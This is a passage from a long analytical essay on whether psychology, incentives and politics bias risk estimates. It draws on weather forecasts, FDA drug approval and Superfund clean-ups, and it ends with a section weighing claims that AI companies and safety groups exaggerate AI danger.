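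Harris had also run two experiments, which the article omits, about a plane that had to drop its bomb over either a city or empty fields. Nobody in the story could change the outcome, and the estimates for city and fields did not differ. But with only 61 and 110 usable participants, those experiments could easily have missed a gap of three points. In a later version with 205 people, the air force was choosing a training site where debris might fall on a town or on wasteland. Severity raised the estimates when the air force asked for the estimate and could still choose another site, but not when it had no alternative. The difference between those two results was not significant, so the evidence that control matters comes mainly from the farmer's fence experiment.

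An error of three to five percentage points is modest when the true chance is 50%. The experiments reveal much less about rare events. The volunteers answered on a scale with steps of five percentage points, so nobody could answer 1 in 1,000, let alone the 1 in 10,000 that concerns regulators. Even the people who read about sour apples estimated the smallest proportion at 13% on average, when it was under 5%. Whether dread multiplies people's estimates of a tiny probability by 1.1 or by 10 remains unknown.

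It is also unclear whether the volunteers believed the higher number or merely reported it. A 1999 bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese suggests that belief can shift. Buyers and sellers of a used truck privately estimated the price at which the other side would walk away. Their opponents never saw these estimates, yet the estimates erred in the direction that asymmetric loss predicts. When participants learned the real limits at the end, some decided that their opponents were lying.

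Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed that people with a stake in an event feel aroused, mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely, and raise their estimate of its likelihood whether it is good or bad. In four studies, he found that arousal raised likelihood judgements for desirable and undesirable events alike, and he attributed the rise to this mistake. He also found both optimism and pessimism among football fans. If he was right, people would overestimate the likelihood of both a feared catastrophe and a hoped-for cure.

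Vosgerau's finding has not held up in retesting so far. Its entry in FORRT's public catalogue of replication attempts, *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, lists one attempt, by de Molière and Harris in 2016, and records it as a failure. They repeated the original procedure and also tested the idea in other ways, and their pooled analysis favoured no effect. Harris had a rival explanation to defend, so a replication by a second team would be useful. Until then, Vosgerau's result is weak support for any claim about risk estimates.

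### Paying to remove a threat

Experiments on overreaction to frightening risks often measure how much people would pay to remove a risk, not how likely they think it is. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue that strong emotion makes people neglect probability. As evidence, they point out that people value removing two risks almost equally when both involve the same dreadful outcome, even if one is far more likely. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer, and also $100 to remove a 1 in a million risk, is ignoring a tenfold difference. But that person may accept both numbers as true, so the error is in the decision, and an analyst could make it without misjudging any probability.

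In *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019) also measured payment, asking Americans whether they would pay a stated yearly sum to eliminate a hazard in their drinking water. In separate surveys, the average amount was $157 for traces of prescription drugs (4,462 respondents), $159 for the chemical BPA from plastic bottles (2,797) and $147 for the weedkiller atrazine (812).

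To interpret these sums, Viscusi and colleagues valued preventing one death at $10 million. At that rate, paying $157 a year makes sense if the hazard kills 1.57 people in 100,000 annually, or about 5,100 Americans, roughly as many as died from work injuries in 2017. The actual risks seem far lower. The World Health Organization found that drug residues in drinking water were typically below a thousandth of the smallest dose that has a medical effect.

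The comparison makes the overreaction look larger than it was. The calculation applies household sums to every person in the country. Correcting for this, at about 2.5 people per household, gives an implied toll nearer 2,000 deaths from each hazard. Respondents may also have wanted to avoid the non-fatal harms that the survey text described, such as birth defects in laboratory animals. The payments were also hypothetical. Nobody in the atrazine survey faced a price above $100, so the $147 average comes from a statistical model that extrapolates beyond that price.

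The atrazine survey also shows that the amount people would pay is a poor guide to whether they think they are at risk. Only 15% of respondents thought the weedkiller put them at risk, while 48% were unsure and 37% thought it did not. Those who thought they were at risk would pay $229 a year on average, the unsure would pay $168, and those who thought they faced no risk would still pay $83. Viscusi and colleagues attribute much of this to a dislike of unknown odds. They worry that officials can come under pressure to act from many people who don't claim to be in danger.

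Willingness to pay did not rise with publicity in the survey on prescription drugs. The number of national news stories rose from 109 in May 2008 to 296 in October 2009, but the share of respondents willing to pay $200 was six percentage points lower in the later surveys. Viscusi and colleagues think familiarity helped people recognize that the hazard was minor. The later surveys also took place during the worst of a recession, which could have reduced willingness to pay.

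### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

Weather forecasters state probabilities every day and soon learn whether it rained, so their records offer a test outside the laboratory. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 forecasts, collected from the American broadcaster's website over 14 months, with the rain recorded at weather stations near 42 cities.

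When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained 5.5% of the time. The channel issued that forecast 4,930 times, and rain followed about 270 times, compared with about 990 if the forecast had been accurate. Its short-range forecasts between 40% and 90% were close to the observed frequencies. The overall averages show a smaller error because they mix the bad forecasts with the good ones.

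| Days ahead | Average stated chance of rain | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% |

The Weather Channel has admitted to overstating low probabilities of rain. The popular explanation, which Nate Silver helped to spread, is that viewers blame a forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but hardly notice when predicted rain doesn't fall. This is another case of asymmetric loss, here to the forecaster's reputation. Overstating mainly the low probabilities fits this explanation, since raising 5% to 20% might persuade someone to pack an umbrella, while anyone who hears 60% has probably packed one already.

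Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with one of the channel's meteorologists, suggested a more mundane cause. Forecasters edited the description of the weather rather than the probability. When they changed "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", for example, software adjusted the probability to match. The overstatement was worst between April and September, which fits either explanation, because those are the months when people plan picnics and also when forecasters would most often need to add an isolated thunderstorm.

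Some errors did not come from human caution. Forecasters rarely adjusted forecasts more than six days ahead, and these nearly automatic forecasts were too low on average for the seventh day and much too high for the eighth. The channel also avoided forecasting a 50% chance. For the eighth day it gave a 60% chance 4,082 times and a 50% chance only 95 times, a gap that the weather could not have produced.

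*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) found less overstatement in a much larger sample, almost 13 million forecasts from three providers over two years. Rain followed about 16% of the channel's 20% forecasts in California and Nevada, and about 17% in six south-eastern states. These percentages pool forecasts from one to nine days ahead, so they aren't directly comparable with the same-day 5.5%. By contrast, three-day forecasts from the National Weather Service, the US government's forecaster, understated the chance of rain by about six points on average. The public presumably blames a government forecaster for missed storms too, so blame can't be the whole explanation.

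### Optimism

Neil Weinstein reported the opposite tendency in 1980, and many studies since have also found that people think themselves less likely than others to suffer misfortunes. Hope may not be the cause, because later experiments suggest that people comparing themselves with the average person think about their own chances and forget that the average person's chances are similar. They therefore rate themselves less likely than average to suffer rare misfortunes but more likely than average to suffer common ones.

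The evidence that people believe what they want is mixed. Bar-Hillel and Budescu collected about 1,300 probability judgements in 1995, and only 30% rated good outcomes as more probable than neutral ones. Like Harris and colleagues, they kept the objective probabilities visible to participants throughout. Hope seems to affect judgements more when the evidence is open to interpretation.

In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed people a chart of an asset's past prices and paid them for accurate predictions. He also gave each person a sum that either rose or fell with the later price. Those who stood to gain from a high price predicted higher prices than those who stood to gain from a low one, even though a cautious person would have hedged by leaning the other way. Larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce the bias, but charts with less uncertainty did. Simmons and Massey (2012) found that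 sports fans kept predicting wins for their favourite teams even when offered large rewards for accuracy. The fans' answers to follow-up questions suggested that many believed their predictions.

Wishful thinking also occurs with threats. In experiments where one visual pattern signals an unpleasant outcome, participants tend to report seeing the harmless pattern, especially when the two are hard to tell apart. These findings are compatible with the orchard results, because a correct estimate in the orchard could have saved the child, while participants in the pattern experiments could not avoid the outcome by identifying the pattern correctly. An optimistic mistake did them little harm and spared them some anxiety.

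Seybert and Bloomfield observe that there is strong evidence that people bet more heavily on outcomes they want, but only weak evidence that wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely. In their two experiments with laboratory markets, traders took other people's hopeful bets as a sign of favourable information, and their own beliefs became too optimistic. Precautions might spread fear in the same way if the public takes an expensive safety measure as proof that officials know of a serious danger, though the experiments didn't test that.

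### Trained analysts

Like the volunteers who advised the farmer, risk analysts are nearly always making estimates that someone will use for a decision, and they may overestimate for the same reason. But the volunteers gave a quick impression of a picture and didn't have to defend it, while analysts build calculations from written inputs that reviewers can check. The 27-fold overstatement at Superfund sites came from documented choices of input, and an unconscious shift of three points could not have produced it.

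The few studies of professionals are hard to interpret. A 1981 reanalysis by Thomas Wallsten found that radiographers overrated the chance that a mass was a malignant tumour rather than a cyst or a normal variation. In the 1980s Allan Murphy and his colleagues found that weather forecasters overestimated the chance of severe weather. Dread may explain both results, but malignant tumours and severe storms are also rare, and people tend to overestimate rare events whether or not they are frightening.

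The Weather Channel's forecasters were accurate at mid-range probabilities, so lack of skill doesn't explain their errors at low ones. Those errors persisted despite daily feedback. People who forecast meltdowns, pandemics and AI catastrophes get almost no feedback, so a habit of overestimating or underestimating risk could last a whole career.

Analysts of catastrophic risk also work with ambiguous evidence. Hopes seem to distort judgement most when evidence is ambiguous, and what an analyst hopes for may depend on the employer. An agency's analysts may worry about blame and budgets. A company that owns a hazard is more like the participants in Mayraz's experiment, who earned more if a price moved in a particular direction. TEPCO, for example, would have had to pay for defences at Fukushima if its managers had accepted their staff's 2008 tsunami calculation.

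## Incentives of regulators and campaigners to overstate risk

Critics of high risk estimates have suggested that people in public life may want them because officials fear blame, agencies and campaigns need money, some companies profit from strict rules on their rivals, and frightening claims gain credibility through repetition. Such a motive can explain an inflated estimate only if someone who has it also controls an input to the calculation or how the result is labelled. An anxious official who controls neither can still make a strict decision, but can't change the estimate.

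### Blame and drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new medicine before a company can sell it. Its officials have more to fear from approving a drug that kills people than from rejecting one that would have saved lives. People killed by an approved drug can be identified, and lawyers can take up their cases, but nobody can say which patients died for lack of a rejected one.

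Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that this asymmetry distorts drug approval. In the early 1980s they ran a training course for FDA officials and asked the officials why they were reluctant to base decisions on their own best judgement of an uncertain side effect. Most answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, a morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe but that the FDA had never approved for that use.

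A simple model shows how such dread changes a decision. Suppose a drug's benefits raise a patient's chance of survival by i and its side effects lower it by r. A patient who only wants to survive should take the drug whenever i is larger than r. Someone who thinks a death caused by the drug is worse than a death caused by the disease multiplies r by a weight w, and accepts the drug only when i is larger than w × r. With w = 1.5, a drug with a 10% chance of killing the patient must have more than a 15% chance of saving them. Zeckhauser's wife faced this kind of choice when she had advanced breast cancer. Her doctors disliked a bone marrow transplant that killed 4% of patients, but when pressed they guessed that it would raise her chance of survival by ten percentage points. Only a weight above 2.5 would have justified refusing it. She had the transplant and recovered.

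An agency that reports r honestly and uses a weight of 1.5 will refuse exactly the same drugs as one that treats both kinds of death equally but overstates r by half. A record of strict decisions therefore can't show whether an agency's estimates are inflated.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe how an analyst who was unsure of both the risk and the benefit might bias the estimates by adding a margin of error to the risk and subtracting one from the benefit. If the margins for the transplant were four and six points, an expected gain of six points would become an apparent loss of four. But they concede that such biases at the FDA "are not well documented", and the only explicit case they give is the agency's assessment of seafood after the BP oil spill.

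Their best experimental evidence also concerns decisions. Viscusi had asked 91 state judges to imagine running a drug company that could sell only one of two versions of a drug used in medical scans. The old one was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was 1 in 150,000, though scientists' opinions ranged from zero to 1 in 50,000. The old drug was the choice of 57% of the judges, which over a million patients would mean ten deaths instead of an expected 6.7. They mostly explained that an uncertain drug would expose the company to greater liability if a patient died. They had the right estimate in front of them and chose the more dangerous drug anyway. (They were also playing a company, which pays damages, and not a regulator.)

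Experience after approval gives a rough check on the FDA's risk estimates. The agency approved 548 new chemical entities between 1975 and 1999. It later added a boxed warning, which it reserves for serious or life-threatening side effects, to 45 of them, and 16 left the market. The agency had presumably underestimated the risks of many of those drugs. There is no such record for drugs an agency refuses, so it could overstate their dangers for decades without finding out.

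Drugs that foreign regulators approved first provide partial evidence about the missing cases. Once in the United States, these drugs caused adverse reactions at a higher rate than drugs the FDA approved first. Viscusi and Zeckhauser suspect that companies take their doubtful drugs abroad first, or that the FDA spends longer reviewing drugs that look risky. If the longer reviews explain the pattern, the FDA's suspicions had some basis.

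### Budgets, courts and coalitions

Under the budget theory, an agency that can point to an alarming problem gets more money and staff. According to a book review published by the Independent Institute, an American free-market think tank, regulators treat "any measurable risk" as a chance to justify and expand their work. The theory is plausible but hard to test with budgets alone, because legislators would also give more money to an agency that had found a real danger. In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote that risk assessors were much in demand, partly because newer hazards are harder to measure though often no less serious. This could be read as an admission of self-interest, but it would also be true if the hazards were real.

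Campaign groups have a similar motive to overstate risk, since a large and simple number attracts donors and journalists. Most campaigners don't calculate the estimates they use, but they can quote an upper bound without saying that it is one.

A legal threshold can give regulators a more direct reason to overstate risk. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, notes that in 1980 the US Supreme Court required OSHA to show that a risk was "significant" before regulating it. The court did not say how large a significant risk was, but said that a 1 in a billion cancer risk from a glass of water would not qualify. An official who wants a new rule therefore needs a large enough estimate, and an assessor choosing between two defensible data sets knows which one will meet the test. Belzer complained of this situation in the case of cadmium.

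If agencies chose inputs to get their rules past the courts, their risk estimates for proposed rules would cluster just above the level that courts accept as justifying a rule. That pattern would be ambiguous, because an honest agency would also drop hazards whose estimates fell below that level. Courts can also vacate rules, as they did with the methylene chloride rule in 2026.

Companies may join calls for strict rules that hurt their competitors more than themselves. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle named such alliances after "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the bans removed their legal competition for the day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons and gain support from both groups.

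A standard example of Yandle's theory is the American clean air law of 1977, which in effect made new coal-fired power stations install scrubbers to remove sulphur, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups supported this, as did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who feared competition from cleaner western coal. Neither group needed to exaggerate the harm from sulphur, and the coal producers' interest affected the choice of remedy. The theory is good at predicting who will support a rule and what form it will take, but is much less useful for explaining the risk estimate behind it. Most companies also have more to gain from low estimates of their own products' risks than from high estimates of a rival's. Critics of AI companies now use the same theory, although those companies are warning about their own product.

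### Alarm that feeds on itself

People judge a danger more likely when examples of it come easily to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) uses this heuristic to explain public scares. In an availability cascade, a claim seems more plausible as more people repeat it, which leads still more people to repeat it. Some assume that those repeating it must know something, while others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who try to start such cascades "availability entrepreneurs".

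People can overstate a risk without anyone lying. Suppose the residents of a town initially think there is a 50% chance that a chemical in their soil is dangerous. Each has one private clue, such as a relative's illness, that is right 60% of the time, and they give their opinions in turn. If the first two both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if her own clue suggests otherwise, because two clues outweigh one. Everybody after her is in the same position, so a hundred people may say the chemical is dangerous on the evidence of two. If it is harmless, the first two will both be wrong 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time.

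The arithmetic is the same if the chemical is dangerous, with a 16% chance that the town wrongly concludes straight away that it is safe. Cascades can therefore produce errors in either direction. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) argues that people who ignore probability altogether can also make either error, worrying far too much about a remote danger or treating a real one as if it did not exist.

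There is also some evidence that people lean towards the higher estimate when sources disagree about a risk. Viscusi found this when a government body and an industry group disagreed, whichever side gave the higher figure. If one source says 2 in 100,000 and an equally trusted source says 10 in 100,000, people behave as if the risk were above the average of 6 in 100,000. So a campaigner who publishes a high estimate can expect it to move public opinion, even if somebody else publishes a low one.

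Kuran and Sunstein think that cascades of public alarm influence legislators, agencies and courts, but the alarm may not affect official risk estimates. They propose protecting civil servants from mass demands for new rules and giving the public an accessible scientific database. Both remedies assume that experts' estimates are sounder than popular belief, so in this theory technical estimates mainly serve to correct cascades.

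They also accept that campaigns can do good. Public pressure over asbestos, for example, came too late. According to Viscusi, American regulators were lax about asbestos, although the danger was substantial and cheap to reduce, until a wave of lawsuits led to stringent standards. Some observers thought those standards too strict.

### Clean-up targets at 130 waste sites

When the EPA cleans up a Superfund site, it sets a target for how much cancer risk may remain. Viscusi and Hamilton's *Are Risk Regulators Rational?* examined the targets at 130 sites and concluded that political variables and biases in risk perception largely explained them. These biases were the availability heuristic and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen. Politics also affected how much the agency spent per cancer case avoided, especially at the least efficient clean-ups.

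According to a review of the researchers' companion book, also from the Independent Institute, the EPA gave more attention to places with strong environmental groups, legislators with pro-environment voting records, or high voter turnout. Residents had good reason to lobby for an expensive clean-up, since taxpayers elsewhere would pay most of the bill.

Regulators also did not distinguish risks to people living near a site from risks to people who might live there one day. Viscusi retells a case that puzzled Stephen Breyer, the Supreme Court justice. The EPA wanted a swamp where no children were eating the soil to be clean enough for them to eat it on more than 200 days a year. It was already clean enough for them to do so on just over 60 days a year.

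This is good evidence that the strictness of a clean-up depended partly on local politics, but much weaker evidence that risk estimates were inflated. Contractors normally calculated the risks, and agency staff then reviewed the calculations. Much of the 27-fold overstatement at Superfund sites came from high defaults, such as the one for drinking water, that applied in every county. Voter turnout in one county can't explain them. Fear of blame in Washington could have shaped these national defaults years earlier, but comparing sites can't detect an error that affects them all equally.

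A variation on the study could detect local pressure on the estimates. Researchers would divide each site's official estimate by one made with average inputs, then check whether the ratio was larger where environmental groups were stronger. Local pressure could have affected the estimates because contractors had some discretion over which future uses of the land to consider.

Katherine Probst, in *The Superfund Debate* in Issues in Science and Technology, objected to the standard of efficiency in Hamilton and Viscusi's companion book. They judged clean-ups by the number of cancer cases avoided across a population, whereas the EPA looked at the risk to an exposed individual. Suppose a family of five faces a 1 in 100 risk from its well, and a city of a million faces a 1 in 10 million risk from its water supply. The expected number of cases is 0.05 for the family and 0.1 for the city, so the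 population standard puts the city first. Many people who understand these numbers would still help the family first.

Probst also said that the analysis counted mainly cancers, while the chief health concern at mining sites, which are some of the most expensive to clean up, is often nerve damage from lead. A clean-up there could look wasteful only because the analysis left out its main benefit. She added that in 1995 the EPA had started to base clean-ups on the likely future use of the land, which addressed part of the researchers' complaint.

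### Pressures that lower estimates

Companies have the clearest motive to want low estimates of their products' risks, and they pay for much of the research. In 2005 Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes reviewed animal studies of low doses of the plastics chemical BPA. More than 90% of the government-funded studies reported significant effects, and none of the industry-funded ones did. Many of the studies that found nothing significant had used a strain of rat poorly suited to detecting the effects of oestrogen, which BPA imitates. This case shows how a sponsor's interest can affect a result through the choice of animal. But there were only 11 industry-funded studies, and academic researchers have difficulty publishing negative results, which may explain part of the gap.

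Finkel argued that companies pursue the reassessments they expect to favour them. Suppose, for example, that a regulator's estimates for 100 chemicals are unbiased, so that better research would lower 50 of them and raise the other 50. Companies pay for new work on 30 chemicals whose estimates they expect to fall, and they are right 80% of the time. The published record will then show 24 reductions and six increases. A reader could easily conclude that the regulator exaggerates, when the pattern comes from how the companies chose the chemicals. Finkel acknowledged that researchers who unexpectedly discover a hazard are often obliged to report it.

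Underestimates also occur where no company's profits are at stake. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse and colleagues compared past climate projections with later observations and found that scientists had tended to understate several effects of warming, including the rise in sea level. They argued that scientists err "on the side of least drama" because their profession values restraint and detachment and they fear looking alarmist. This is also a case of asymmetric loss, but unlike an official who fears the next thalidomide, these scientists have more to lose from overstating a risk than from understating it.

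Brysse and colleagues' review of climate projections is stronger evidence than a theory about motives, because it compared some projections with what actually happened. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 sea-level projections were low partly because they left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, which the models of the time could not represent well. Still, Brysse and colleagues chose which projections to examine, and climate research also produced the much-criticised high-emissions scenario RCP 8.5.

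Regulators also face pressure to be less cautious. AIDS activists protested against the FDA in October 1988, and two weeks later the agency announced a faster approval process for HIV drugs. A 1992 law then set time limits for reviews and let the agency charge companies fees. The median review time for a standard drug fell from 22 months in 1993 to about 12 in 2003. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that longer reviews tend to reduce later harm and that accelerated approvals increase it. They also think the FDA, like any agency, hesitates to admit past mistakes, which would make it slow to raise its risk estimate for a drug it has already approved. Political leaders can also reward low risk estimates, as the White House did with its May 2025 order.

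### Telling overstatement from precaution

A motive to distort a risk estimate is a reason to check it, but doesn't show whether it is wrong. The nuclear industry's lobbyists had a strong motive to call the fire estimates too high, and plant records mostly supported that claim. The Weather Channel had a motive to overstate small chances of rain, but rainfall records were needed to show that it did.

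Finkel pointed out that a statistical procedure is biased only if it misses, on average, the quantity it is supposed to estimate, so critics also need to say what that quantity was. A stacked estimate labelled as a 95th percentile is biased by that test, but the error doesn't require bad faith. *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits* (Belzer, 2012) suggests that policy choices built into the methods are at least as common a problem as officials who interfere with the science.

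Strict regulators might simply be giving people what they want. Viscusi and Zeckhauser call it an almost philosophical question whether the FDA should share the public's dislike of uncertain risks. If it doesn't, it overrules the people it serves, but if it does, it will sometimes accept a drug and reject a safer one with the same benefits.

They argue that disliking uncertain drugs is also a mistake, because trying one offers a chance to learn. Suppose a known drug keeps a patient healthy half the time in each of two periods, so he can expect one healthy period. A new drug also works half the time on average, but its true success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. If it works in the first period, the chance that it will work again rises to 67%, and if it fails he can switch to the known drug. He can expect 0.5 × 1.67 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.085 healthy periods. The advantage comes from the second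 period, so the argument gives no reason to prefer the uncertain drug for a single exposure.

House prices are one test of what people near waste sites want. Greenstone and Gallagher compared the areas around the first 400 sites that Superfund chose for clean-up with those around 290 that narrowly missed qualifying. Nearly two decades later they could not detect any effect of the clean-ups on local prices, and in their preferred estimates the benefits were far below the average cost of $43 million. If buyers had placed a high value on the EPA's caution, prices should have risen. However, buyers may know little about what remains in the ground, and house prices don't reflect what people elsewhere think the government owes to those who live near a dump. The drinking-water surveys suggest that people do value caution, since respondents said they would pay to remove hazards that are probably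 minor.

Precaution can also be inconsistent. Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What?*, argues that nobody can be cautious about everything, because every precaution creates hazards of its own. Refusing to approve a drug, for example, protects patients from its side effects but puts those who needed it at risk. A cautious policy often seems to give clear guidance only because one danger comes to mind more easily than the others.

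The clearest way to distinguish overstatement from precaution would be to give two groups of analysts the same data but different incentives. If the group whose employer would gain from a high number reported a higher mean, the incentive would have affected the estimate. If both groups reported the same mean and that employer only made a stricter decision, that would be precaution. The EPA is now creating a rough version of this experiment by moving the work of estimating toxicity into the offices that write its rules. Outsiders could compare estimates from before and after the move, but only if someone reanalyzed the old data, because the agency has also changed its methods and priorities.

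One way to tell whether an agency is being cautious or exaggerating a risk is to check whether it publishes its mean estimate next to the upper limit. A cautious agency loses little by publishing both and explaining why it regulates on the upper limit, while one that needs a frightening number to win in court or attract money has more to lose. Refusing to publish the mean would be suspicious but not conclusive, since some agencies can't calculate one without guessing how likely each rival model is to be right.

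## The charge that AI companies and safety organisations exaggerate danger

Makers of dangerous products usually play the danger down, as tobacco and energy companies did. Some AI companies do the reverse, and their executives have signed a public statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Critics say that such warnings may win regulation that hurts smaller rivals, make a product sound powerful, or draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. They also say that researchers and charities that study catastrophe may depend on other people's fear for their income. As with regulators, none of these motives would by itself show that an estimate is wrong.

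### Warnings as a route to regulation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House's "AI czar", made the best-known recent accusation. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending public rules for private gain. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, called himself "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

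Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology start-ups, had made the argument more fully in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed Yandle's categories of bootleggers and Baptists. In his account, the Baptists were people who sincerely feared AI, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit if the government approved a handful of AI suppliers and shut out start-ups and freely available models.

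If complying with a rule costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million spends half. But the start-up is at this disadvantage only if the rule covers it. California's 2024 bill on catastrophic AI risk, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53, the 2025 state law that Anthropic endorsed, puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Small companies would not pay the compliance costs themselves, but they could still suffer indirectly, for example if a large developer stopped releasing a free model that they build on, which was one of Andreessen's worries.

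Lobbying records are the best documents for testing this accusation, and they differ between companies. In May 2023 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable AI systems, which could protect OpenAI from competitors. A month later *Time* published a paper that OpenAI had given to European officials in 2022. In it, the company argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. Systems labelled high-risk would have faced strict duties under the EU's planned AI law. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic wrote to the state's governor that month that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain.

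OpenAI's record is consistent with a company that supports regulation in general but resists specific rules. That is a fair reason for cynicism, but it suggests that the company faces pressure to understate danger when a specific rule is at stake. Anthropic's record is closer to what Sacks described, since it supported state rules, but a company that believed its own warnings would also support them.

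Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rebutted the charge and stressed his agreement with Vice-President JD Vance, and that the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. All this is weak evidence about motives, because a company under attack from the White House would want to sound agreeable whatever it believed.

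The accusers have interests too. Venture capitalists make money when the start-ups they own face fewer rules, so anyone who discounts Clark's fear because of his shares in Anthropic should discount Sacks's and Andreessen's confidence as well. In his post, Sacks also didn't name any estimate that he thought was too high. As with the FDA's drug decisions, a company can want a strict rule for selfish reasons and still report the risk honestly.

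### Danger as advertising

A company that says its model might help someone build a weapon also implies that the model is very capable. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday encourages investment, feeds a race between nations and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers, often while investing heavily in it.

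*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers these claims carefully. Investment in generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings had caused the rise. They think it more likely that ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, prompted both the investment and the worry. Some warnings, such as those about existing language models and biological design tools helping people to make weapons, also do little to advertise AI as all-powerful. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk and so has an interest in the question. Still, the timing of ChatGPT's release supports the paper's explanation.

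A better test is whether companies make sacrifices that a mere advertiser would avoid. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. A company that only wanted publicity could have announced the danger and released the model anyway. But the delay lost OpenAI little revenue, because it was not yet selling access to its models, and a model too dangerous to release made good publicity. The episode is therefore only limited evidence that OpenAI took a risk seriously, and that risk was misuse, not extinction.

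In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements with staff discouraged them from alerting regulators to safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted to restrict discussion of harm. Such restrictions are hard to reconcile with a strategy of spreading fear, but they fit a strategy of controlling it, in which executives could talk about distant catastrophe on their own terms while lawyers stopped employees from discussing recent tests.

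A carmaker has a commercial reason to advertise a car's top speed, but the figure can still be accurate. To show that an AI company inflates danger to sell its products, a critic would have to find capability claims that independent testers could not reproduce, or internal documents in which staff rate a danger lower than the company does in its press releases.

### Extinction and present harms

Many critics of extinction talk care less about the estimated probability of extinction than about where attention goes. AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is a moderate example. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to giving superintelligence outsized attention when existing models already need urgent governance.

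Swoboda and colleagues set out the popular version of the charge as a formal argument. The first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, lets companies frame the discussion around the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.

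They ask whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Most of the effects fail at least one of these tests. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, for instance, and did so long before anyone worried about AI. On legislation, California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed SB 1047, the one aimed at catastrophe. He said it could burden the state's AI companies, and that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller ones that might be just as disruptive. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

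Swoboda and colleagues are less convincing when they suggest that attention isn't a fixed quantity. Public attention may grow, but regulators have limited staff and legislatures have limited time. Swoboda and colleagues do allow for some trade-offs. For example, cleaning biased and abusive material out of training data might help with present harms but do nothing to stop a superhuman system from escaping control. Their evidence shows that concern about present harms did not collapse while extinction talk spread, but it can't show how much attention those harms would have received otherwise.

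The distraction argument can hold even if the extinction estimate is right. Someone could believe in a 5% chance of catastrophe and still think that the officials best able to reduce fraud should work on fraud. Many people who make the argument also think the estimate is far too high, and they tend not to separate the two claims. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, for example, told *El País* in 2024 that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative" and also that it took the focus away from more important problems. Evidence about AI can test the first claim, but testing the second requires evidence about budgets and news coverage.

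### Money, secrecy and forecasts

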